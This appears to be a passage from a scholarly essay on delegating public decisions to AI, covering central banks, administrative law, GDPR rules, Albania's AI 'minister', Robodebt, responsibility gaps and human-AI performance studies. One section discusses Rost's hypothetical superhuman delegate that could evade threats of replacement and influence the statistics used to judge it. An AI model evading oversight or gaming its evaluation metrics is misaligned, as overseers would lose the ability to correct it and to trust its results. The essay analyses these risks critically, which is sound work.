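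Wide use of a system is weak evidence that a society has agreed to it. A society has decided only if a body that can speak for it raised the question openly and had at least one realistic alternative. Adoption without such a decision, as happened with email, isn't always harmful.

### Central banks

Democracies have long delegated important decisions to unelected officials. Politicians who set interest rates have a reason to cut them before an election and leave the inflation to their successors, so many countries have given the job to an independent central bank. Few citizens could explain how the bank chooses a rate. This can still be democratic, because elected politicians set the aim, such as 2% inflation, and the bank only decides how to reach it.

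According to Rost, three checks keep a central bank accountable. It publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its leaders have to testify before the legislature, and politicians can replace those leaders through the appointments process. The checks are largely independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face a hostile committee. Legislators also have staff economists, and even without a degree in economics they can ask why inflation has been 6% for two years when the target is 2%.

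Societies can also take back power they have delegated. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the British Treasury give the Bank instructions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, though the Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. This is meta-autonomy for a whole country, with a procedure set out in advance.

### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

American administrative law has more detailed rules for such arrangements. It governs expert agencies, which know more about their subjects than the Congress that created them or the courts that supervise them, but may stray from their purpose. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) uses this law to ask when people should let AI systems help govern AI. He calls his analysis preliminary and has in mind tasks such as deciding which risks a company should test for first, but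 his questions apply just as well to decisions about nursery places.

Under a rule dating from a 1928 Supreme Court case, Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Telling a nursery admissions system to rank families fairly would give it almost no guidance, whereas it would have a good deal if told to put siblings of current pupils first, then children of single parents who work, and then those who live nearest. For "major questions", Congress must also be extremely explicit that it is delegating. By the same standard, a council that let a system rank applicants would not have authorized it to close a nursery, even if that were the most efficient way to shorten the list.

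Caputo suggests that some decisions should perhaps stay with people, or go to AI systems only under close human instruction. His examples are setting the level at which a risk from AI becomes critical and military use of autonomous AI. For a lesser threshold, such as when a company must examine a new model thoroughly, he would let an AI system do the research and propose a figure. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject that figure, and the system would then only be giving advice.

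The rules that keep an agency answerable are especially useful because they work even when the supervisor knows less than the agency. A court may be unable to judge whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but it can still check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards. Agencies also have to announce proposed rules and invite comments, which Caputo values partly because the public knows things that experts don't. For instance, parents in the town could point out that the nursery nearest to them on the map is across a motorway.

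The duty to give true reasons is hard to apply to an AI system, which can produce a plausible justification for almost any ranking. Caputo hopes that studying the inner workings of these systems, or monitoring their written reasoning, will eventually give people more insight into the real reasons for a machine's decisions than they have into an official's. A council can already test some of the reasons a system gives. If the stated reason for a family's place is distance, an officer can rerun the ranking with an address two kilometres closer and see whether the place changes.

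Supervisors can also tighten their control when they think a delegate has too much freedom. American courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of the law that created it when that law was unclear. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024, and the agencies could not stop it. As Caputo puts it, the Court acted because deference left agencies with too much autonomy and too little oversight.

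### A delegate that nobody can supervise

All these controls assume that the people in charge can tell how well the delegate is doing and can stop it. Rost argues that both assumptions could fail if the delegate were an AI system far more capable than any person or institution. He imagines giving this system one limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could override it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. He even assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job.

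The three checks on a central bank would then all fail, because each depends on people being able to evaluate the delegate. Publishing the system's reasoning would help only readers who could follow it. A committee could not judge answers it did not understand, and it could threaten to replace the system only if the system could not evade the threat. People could still judge the system by its results, but Rost sees two difficulties. The system's actions might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also predict and influence the statistics people used to judge it.

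Better explanations would not necessarily help. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. The reasoning of COMPAS, a program that some American judges consult about the risk that an offender will commit another crime, is merely hidden. Its developer kept the method as a trade secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges go on using the program as long as they received warnings about its limitations. The developer could have ended the secrecy by publishing the method, but publication would achieve very little if a system's advantage came from kinds of thinking that people cannot do.

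Rost's argument is persuasive about the system he describes, but people can supervise a delegate cleverer than they are if they can check its results without its help. An AI system might find a timetable for 300 trains that no human planner could have devised, and passengers would still know whether their trains arrived on time. Rost allows for this when he suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. He also suggests having several systems check one another, which would help only if they did not have the same faults.

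His argument therefore gives little reason to worry about letting machines decide timetables or nursery places, but much more reason to worry about foreign policy, where people rarely know what would have happened otherwise. But a society may start by letting a system set timetables and later let it decide foreign policy because it did very well with them.

### Understanding, control and better results

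A machine could produce excellent results and still have no right to govern. One democratic objection is that people cannot consent to rules they do not understand. This objection draws on John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials must justify their use of that power with reasons accessible to those citizens. People cannot judge whether a system's reasons are acceptable if nobody can follow them.

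This objection is too strong if it requires every citizen to understand every rule, since hardly any tax law would meet that standard. Citizens usually rely on opposition parties, journalists and courts to read the rules for them and warn them of problems. The objection applies when none of them can follow the reasoning either.

A second objection concerns control. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which exists wherever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in another person's life. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is dominated even if he is kind and never does it. By this standard, even a benevolent AI system would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. David Estlund, another philosopher Rost discusses, adds that knowing best does not give anyone the right to be in charge, just as a doctor who knows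 what her neighbour should eat has no right to control his diet.

Defenders of machine decisions can reply that bad decisions also take away people's control over their lives. Suppose officials handle 50,000 claims for housing benefit a year and wrongly refuse 4,000 of them, while an AI system would wrongly refuse 1,500. Each year, the system would spare 2,500 families a mistake that might make them lose their home. An equal share of control over officials is little comfort to a family those officials have wrongly left without rent money. If institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just results, as some philosophers believe, there is a strong case for using the system. Raz's thesis also supports using it, since claimants would get what they are due more often.

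The argument that machines get better results depends on an independent standard for what counts as a mistake. Housing benefit has one, because a court can establish who was entitled to it under the law. There is no such standard for how a town should divide its spending between nurseries and care homes. Citizens disagree about that, and politics exists to settle such disagreements, so nobody could show that a system had settled this one better than the citizens would have. Better results are therefore a good reason to let machines apply rules that citizens have made, but a much weaker reason to let machines make the rules.

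A different criticism of Rost's own conclusions is that his imagined system seems bound to fail, because he judges it by standards taken largely from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter.

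### Huq and the right to a human decision

If a society does delegate decisions to machines, it could give people who object a right to have a person decide their case. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible justifications for this right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). People might decide more accurately than machines. A human decision might also give the person concerned a better chance to take part and hear reasons, and it might treat them more as an individual. Finally, machine decisions might harm third parties.

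Huq found that none of the four justifies a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate than people, and officials too can give poor reasons or treat claimants as members of a group. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. This right would address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination through the design and testing of the system as a whole.

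Huq is convincing that the quality of a decision matters. A person wronged by a careless official gains nothing from the official being human. But a right to a good machine decision would not address the objection of the 3,000 residents who voted against having a machine decide at all. It also would not refute Susienka's argument that a defendant is owed the understanding of another person, which does not depend on how accurate the decision is.

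A right to a human decision can restore individual choice where the state decides each case separately. If a taxpayer asks for a human to look at her return, her neighbours' tax bills stay the same. Opting out works badly where people compete for something scarce, such as nursery places. If 20 of the 200 families choose a human ranking, the council must either reserve places for them or merge two lists made in different ways, and either can leave a family on the other list without a place. The town therefore has to choose one method collectively for all the families.

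### Consent in European and British law

European data protection law distinguishes between a person consenting to automated decisions and a law authorising them for everyone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

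The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed. People may withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it, although withdrawal does not undo earlier decisions. According to the preamble, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, especially if one is a public authority. A council could hardly rely on a box that parents tick when applying for a nursery place, because parents who need the place cannot realistically refuse. It would need a law that authorises the system and protects applicants. That seems right, since the state's power over people is the reason both to distrust their individual consent and to require a public decision.

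In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to ask customers for consent.

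Britain has gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles. Organisations may now let a machine alone make most kinds of significant decision about people if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must also tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health data, and explicit consent is one way to satisfy them.

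| Rule | When a machine may make a significant decision alone | What consent does |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | If a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | Permits the decision where neither of the other grounds applies |
| The Commission's 2025 proposal | On the same three grounds, with a wider one for contracts | The same, but companies would need it less often |
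| British law under the 2025 Act | On most ordinary legal grounds, with safeguards | Matters mainly for sensitive data |

One defence of the British approach is that consent was often a formality. Someone who clicks "I agree" because she needs a loan has hardly made a free choice, and she may benefit more from a reliable human review. But the consent request was also her only chance to refuse before the machine decided. Under the new rules she can usually object only afterwards, if she notices that something has gone wrong.

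The Act is also meant to cover cases where a clerk merely signs off on a machine's decision, since it treats a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it. However, ministers may issue regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and they could use this power to strengthen the rule or weaken it.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicly announced his government's delegation to AI on 11 September 2025. He presented Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional Albanian costume, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, responsible for overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. In IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term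 cabinet*, Rama said that gradually transferring procurement decisions to Diella would eliminate opportunities for bribery. This had an obvious appeal because the EU has often criticised corruption in Albanian tenders, and software has no use for money.

A year later, there was no sign that Diella had awarded any contracts. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigated and found in September 2026 that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

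The plan has since become more modest. In November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement with Diella. He also said that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a centralised model in which AI is to analyse risks and prepare documents. If that is all it does, officials will still make the decisions, and the country that seemed to have delegated most boldly will be using AI only as an adviser.

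Few people had a say in Diella's appointment. Rama suggested the idea in the summer of 2025, after his party won the general election, so voters had no chance to judge it. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and parliament approved the new cabinet on 18 September. Thirty-nine opposition members then challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025).

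The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026, mainly on procedural grounds. It held that the decrees were addressed to one particular person and laid down no general rules it could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. Its reasons, summarised in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), also addressed the use of AI in government. The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality and not a member of the cabinet. It said technology cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. It added that the state needs a clear legal framework for using AI and a way to suspend a system whose data may be compromised.

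Two judges dissented. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they wanted the court to rule on the substance and thought that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a question of image. They have a point, because people who believe a machine is in charge may not know which person to blame. The majority's ruling is still a substantial safeguard, since it means that Rama transferred no public power to Diella by calling it a minister.

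The case also shows that a machine is not independent of the people who run it. Soon after the announcement, Kayser-Bril warned in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system nobody could audit would make collusion easy to hide. Someone could favour a bidder by changing the code or the training data, without leaving a trace. Anti-corruption prosecutors have since accused officials at the state agency that built and manages Diella of rigging tenders, allegedly in return for bribes. ABC Color reports no evidence that anyone used Diella for this. Even so, handing tenders to a machine does little to prevent corruption if corruptible officials maintain it, so manual checks are a sensible response.

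Diella's face raises a smaller question of consent. According to DW, the actress Anila Bisha says she agreed in December 2024 to let the government use her face and voice for a chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister. She has sued. Albanians who had used the chatbot to find an official form were in a somewhat similar position, since using it for that did not mean they agreed to let it oversee tenders.

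### Which public decisions people would give to AI

Surveys suggest that the public distinguishes between administering rules and governing. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults on what role AI should play in various tasks (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). About seven in ten accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims, but most wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. A "role" may mean only giving advice, so the first figure does not show that people would let a machine stop somebody's benefits.

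People seem to care a great deal about being able to stop an AI system. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Nearly nine in ten thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public.

Answers to broader questions vary more. In a 2021 survey of 11 European countries by IE University in Spain, 51% of respondents favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. About two-thirds of Spaniards were in favour, while a similar share of Britons were against. Few respondents can have had a particular algorithm in mind, so many may have been expressing an opinion of their politicians.

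Polls like these also count everyone equally, as the nursery referendum did. Most people who approve of using AI to look for benefit fraud do not claim the benefits concerned, and will never have to explain a change in their income to a machine. A government that wants to know whether its citizens accept such a system should ask claimants separately, and again once they have used it.

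## Who answers for the result

A claimant who says in a survey that she accepts an AI system may still object when it stops her own benefits. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because accepting the results of a delegated decision can mean four things. People may expect the system to make errors, bear the consequences of those errors, agree that each outcome is right, or take responsibility for outcomes they did not choose.

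### Four ways to accept a result

Suppose the system that approves small repairs for the thirty households rejects a €180 repair to a leaking pipe. Three months later, a ceiling falls on a visiting piano teacher and breaks her wrist. She loses €9,000 in fees, or €300 per household.

Irene, one of the owners, voted for the system knowing that it would sometimes refuse repairs the building needed. She pays her €300 without complaint, though she thinks this refusal was plainly wrong. But when the teacher asks why nobody fixed the leak, Irene replies that the program decided and that it has nothing to do with her. She pays for the error but doesn't take responsibility for it. Her neighbour Paul cannot afford his share, but he visits the teacher, explains why the owners stopped checking repairs themselves, and apologises.

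Making an informed choice includes foreseeing errors, but delegating freely does not require a promise to agree with every future outcome, which nobody could honestly make. Irene's refusal to answer is harder to judge, because the teacher never chose the system and Irene did not make the decision.

### Control and foresight

People are usually responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies this to ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she is responsible for what happens when she uses it as described. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it sets fire to a house while being used properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

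People have less control over machines that learn, and are less able to foresee what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. It learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for this mistake, which leaves a responsibility gap.

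Human checks cannot always close the responsibility gap. Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and a false alarm can be very distressing for a healthy patient. But if a pathologist had to confirm every diagnosis, the program would be pointless.

Many current AI models do not keep learning while people use them, so the lift is an imperfect comparison. But nobody can yet predict what a large model will do in every new case by inspecting its internal settings.

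Matthias argues that statistics do not settle who is responsible for an error, because a manufacturer who knows that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance still cannot rule errors out. He is right about individual errors, but someone who installs a system knowing that it will be wrong in three cases out of a hundred is responsible for that decision, because she knows the risk and controls whether to install it. This makes the gap in responsibility narrower than it first appears. The thirty households did not control the refusal to fix this pipe, but they chose the system and could have paid a plumber to inspect the building once a year.

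### Signing a blank cheque

One way to close the gap is for somebody to accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) developed this idea in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He had argued that armies should not use robots that make their own decisions to kill, because it would be unfair to blame any person for a robot's war crime and pointless to punish a robot that cannot suffer. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a high-ranking commander sign a "blank check", agreeing to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. A ship's captain similarly accepts blame for her officers when she takes the post. Under their proposal, the army should not deploy the robots if nobody will sign.

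Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend the proposal to all autonomous robots and to whoever switches one on. They insist that the person accept responsibility voluntarily and beforehand. Assigning it to someone against her will would frame her or make her a scapegoat, and a person who volunteers after the harm has done nothing to prevent it. Someone who has already accepted responsibility has good reason to test the robot for longer or leave it switched off. They acknowledge that this might leave useful robots unused, but argue that less autonomous ones could provide most of the benefits.

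The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was reckless, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. If she took every precaution and had good reason to use the robots, she has done nothing wrong, and declaring herself blameworthy does not change that. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot could not have acted without her signature, so she bears an indirect fault that she knowingly accepted. Her signature made the harm possible, but people often make harm possible without being at fault, for instance by lending a careful friend their car. Kiener seems right about blame, although the signature may still be a useful deterrent.

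### How much a declaration can change

Having to explain oneself to the person harmed is a lighter burden than being blamed. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person owes such an explanation if she caused or helped cause a harm she had a duty to guard against, even if she was not at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care.

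By this standard, accidents involving AI leave too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener imagines that Carol wrote a self-driving car's software, which sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. The car skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash, so Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may owe them one too. None of them is excused, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it.

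Because so many people are responsible, the victims cannot question them all, and picking one would be arbitrary. Kiener had earlier argued that people could make themselves answerable by declaring that they were, and critics replied that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. His newer account avoids this objection because in it the people involved are already answerable. If one of them steps forward, the victims can turn to her without treating her unfairly.

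Kiener's position sets a fairly clear limit on what people can choose to take on. Someone who helped to build or use the system can volunteer to answer for it, before or after the harm, but she cannot make herself guilty. A stranger cannot volunteer at all, because she has nothing to explain and might distract attention from those who do. Irene helped to choose the system, and as an owner she has a duty to keep the ceilings safe, so she is not a stranger and already owes the piano teacher an answer. The other 29 households do too, so it would help if one of them offered to speak for the building.

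### What the injured person gets

A volunteer gives the piano teacher somebody to turn to, which helps if she would otherwise have to write to thirty owners, a software company and an insurer. But the offer is worth little if the volunteer has no money, no access to the system's records and no power to change how it works. A person should therefore make sure she has all three before accepting responsibility for a system.

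Punishment is less likely to satisfy the teacher if the volunteer did nothing wrong. Champagne and Tonkens concede that victims may not always be satisfied, but think some fair retribution is better than none. They also doubt that compensation alone would amount to justice. Their doubt is plausible for a massacre, but for a broken wrist, compensation and an honest explanation may well be enough. Kiener thinks if people reliably answered for harm, there would be little need to blame them unless their answers revealed a fault. The teacher should therefore hear the explanation before anyone decides that nobody was to blame.

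She also never agreed that one volunteer should answer for everyone else. If an owner's offer to take responsibility prevented her from questioning the software company, it could leave her worse off. A company could also pay someone with little power to accept responsibility for its system, and many supervisors already have a similar job.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the operator takes the damage, which protects the system and those who designed and managed it.

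One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the misleading controls, and that managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage.

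The same thing can happen to someone whose job is to watch a machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show, as Champagne and Tonkens recount. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez was partly responsible, since she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had designed a test that depended on one person staying alert through hours when almost nothing happened, and it had more control over those conditions than she did.

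A supervisor can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the information, time and authority to change it. Utah's acne pilot may fail this test in its last stage, when every prescription carries a clinician's name but clinicians don't see most of them beforehand. The named clinician will be in a moral crumple zone if patients and courts treat her as the author of a bad prescription, but not if her name is there only so that patients know whom to call and the company answers for the system.

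Long chains of AI agents make moral crumple zones more likely. Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to reduce missed appointments. The agent passes the job to a scheduling agent, which uses a third agent to text patients and cancel the appointment of anyone who does not reply within an hour. A receptionist sees only a summary that reads "40 appointments confirmed or released" and clicks "approve". When a patient misses an urgent scan, the receptionist is the only person named in the record.

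Each agent in this chain is what Tomašev and colleagues call an "unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". For actions that are hard to undo, they recommend "liability firebreaks", which would limit how far an action can pass down a chain without someone accepting liability for it. The clinic could require its manager to approve the rule for cancelling appointments before any agent applied it. Whoever accepts liability has to be a person or a company, because an agent has no money of its own and loses nothing if it is wrong.

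### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated method to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported on it in July 2023.

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people reported with records from the tax office, and its officers investigated some discrepancies, asking employers for payslips where necessary. Under Robodebt, the department instead told people to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, it spread their recorded income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average. From 2016, an online system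 did much of this without an officer.

The method was often wrong for people with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. With averaging, she appears to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her for A$2,275 she doesn't owe.

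Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would require new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that none was needed. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected this finding. Ministers chose to delegate when Cabinet approved the scheme, but Parliament had not changed the law to permit it.

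Benefit recipients bore the consequences of the errors. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When people failed to reply, the department in effect treated their silence as agreement with the result, although some had never received the letter.

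From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages for everyone else. People who challenged their debts could therefore get a ruling on their own case without anyone having to answer for the scheme. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was invalid, and in 2020 it agreed to repay the money. It later agreed to pay compensation, including a further A$475 million in 2025. Taxpayers funded all of this. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct, but most had already left, so their former employer could no longer demote or fine them.

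Robodebt did what its designers intended, so the failure lay in the decision to turn an average into a debt without an officer checking it. The system did not learn, and anyone could have checked its central calculation by hand, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. UNESCO's requirement that responsibility remain with people or legal entities would not have prevented the failure, since the government was legally responsible throughout.

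Kiener's account fits the case better. Ministers, senior officials and lawyers all had a duty to prevent unlawful debts, and for years many of them relied on someone else having checked. A modest version of the blank cheque might have helped. If one senior official had been required to certify in her own name that averaging was lawful before the first letter went out, she would have had a strong reason to ask for the 2014 legal advice.

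## Whether people and machines together decide better than machines alone

Until Robodebt, officers looked into a discrepancy before the department billed anyone, so it is natural to think that somebody should have kept checking. Defenders of the complement principle often generalise from such cases, arguing that people and AI systems make better decisions together than either would alone.

### Two meanings of "better together"

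A person may do better with an AI system than without it, but the pair shows human–AI synergy only if it also does better than the system alone. Decision quality is a reason to keep the person only if there is synergy. A hospital whose doctors make fewer mistakes with new software has good reason to buy it, but doesn't yet know whether the software would make even fewer without the doctors.

Suppose a bank has to decide whether each of 1,000 payments is fraudulent. A machine working alone gets 900 right, and an employee working alone gets 800. When they work together, the employee sees the machine's answer and may override it, which she does 100 times. She corrects a mistake in 40 of these cases and introduces one in the other 60, so the pair gets 900 + 40 − 60 = 880 right.

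Her manager can truthfully report that AI has raised her accuracy from 80% to 88%, although her overrides have also lowered the machine's accuracy from 90% to 88%. She is still fairly good at finding its errors. She caught 40, whereas overriding the same number of cases at random would have caught about 10, since the machine is wrong in one case out of ten.

If she overrides *n* answers and a share *p* of them were wrong, the number of right answers changes by:

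*np* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *n*(2*p* − 1)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than ½, so overrides help only if more than half of them correct real errors. That gets harder as the machine improves. If it got 980 answers right, there would be only 20 errors to find, and an employee who overrode it 40 times or more could not improve the result even if she found them all. If she insisted on her own answer whenever the two disagreed, the pair would get only her 800 right. She has to know which of her disagreements to trust, which is a different skill from spotting fraud.

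The rule assumes that there are only two possible answers and that all mistakes are equally bad. With more than two answers, it is harder for her to help because she may replace one wrong answer with another. It can be easier for her to help when some mistakes are worse than others. If each error she corrects is *c* times as bad as each one she introduces, overrides help when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If each fraud she catches would have cost the bank four times as much as each honest payment she holds up, more than one in five of her overrides must be right, and her 40% is well above that threshold.

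### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. This gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

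The pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI system, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only performance mattered, the experimenters would on average have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The average combines opposite results. The pair beat both the person and the AI system alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI system, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 where the AI system was better. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. The table shows their results alongside the invented bank.

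| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud (the invented bank) | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The bird example is a clear case of synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the machine are also better at judging when to trust it. That seems likely, and such people also risk less, because they can use their own answers and still beat the machine.

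The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they beat it by 0.19. There were only 34 effect sizes for creation, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. In creation tasks, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance.

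These findings are awkward for the complement principle because it mostly concerns human judgment, and the results were worst for judgment tasks. A popular remedy, showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no noticeable difference to how well the pairs did. Still, laboratory tasks may differ a good deal from real work, and the analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor a machine could do alone.

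### Newer models, and people who had no chance to learn

The experiments up to 2023 mostly used older kinds of AI, so newer models might give different results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review in October 2026 for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using almost entirely different studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap. The researchers delegated finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers to AI agents, and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

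Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the review came with a measurement of the AI system working alone. Most research on newer models can therefore show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on AI alone. Pairs did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, but it fits a tentative finding from the earlier analysis.

Two trials have compared doctors working without GPT-4, doctors working with it, and GPT-4 alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. In a second trial (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with access to GPT-4 scored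 about 6.5 points more than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Neither trial found that doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone, and current models are much stronger. But in a written case, somebody has already done a large part of a doctor's work by examining the patient and noting what matters.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments rarely let people learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Typically, participants came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases. Participants were told the correct answers in only 10 of the 74 studies.

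Where participants got this feedback, the pairs beat the better partner by 0.12, and where they did not, the pairs fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI system also explained its answers. With feedback, the pairs then beat the better partner by 0.30, which is also uncertain, and without it they clearly fell short, by 0.31. A plausible reason is that a fluent explanation makes bad advice as persuasive as good advice until people have seen it fail a few times. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Shaw and Nave's participants did reject more wrong advice when they received feedback, but they were also paid for right answers.

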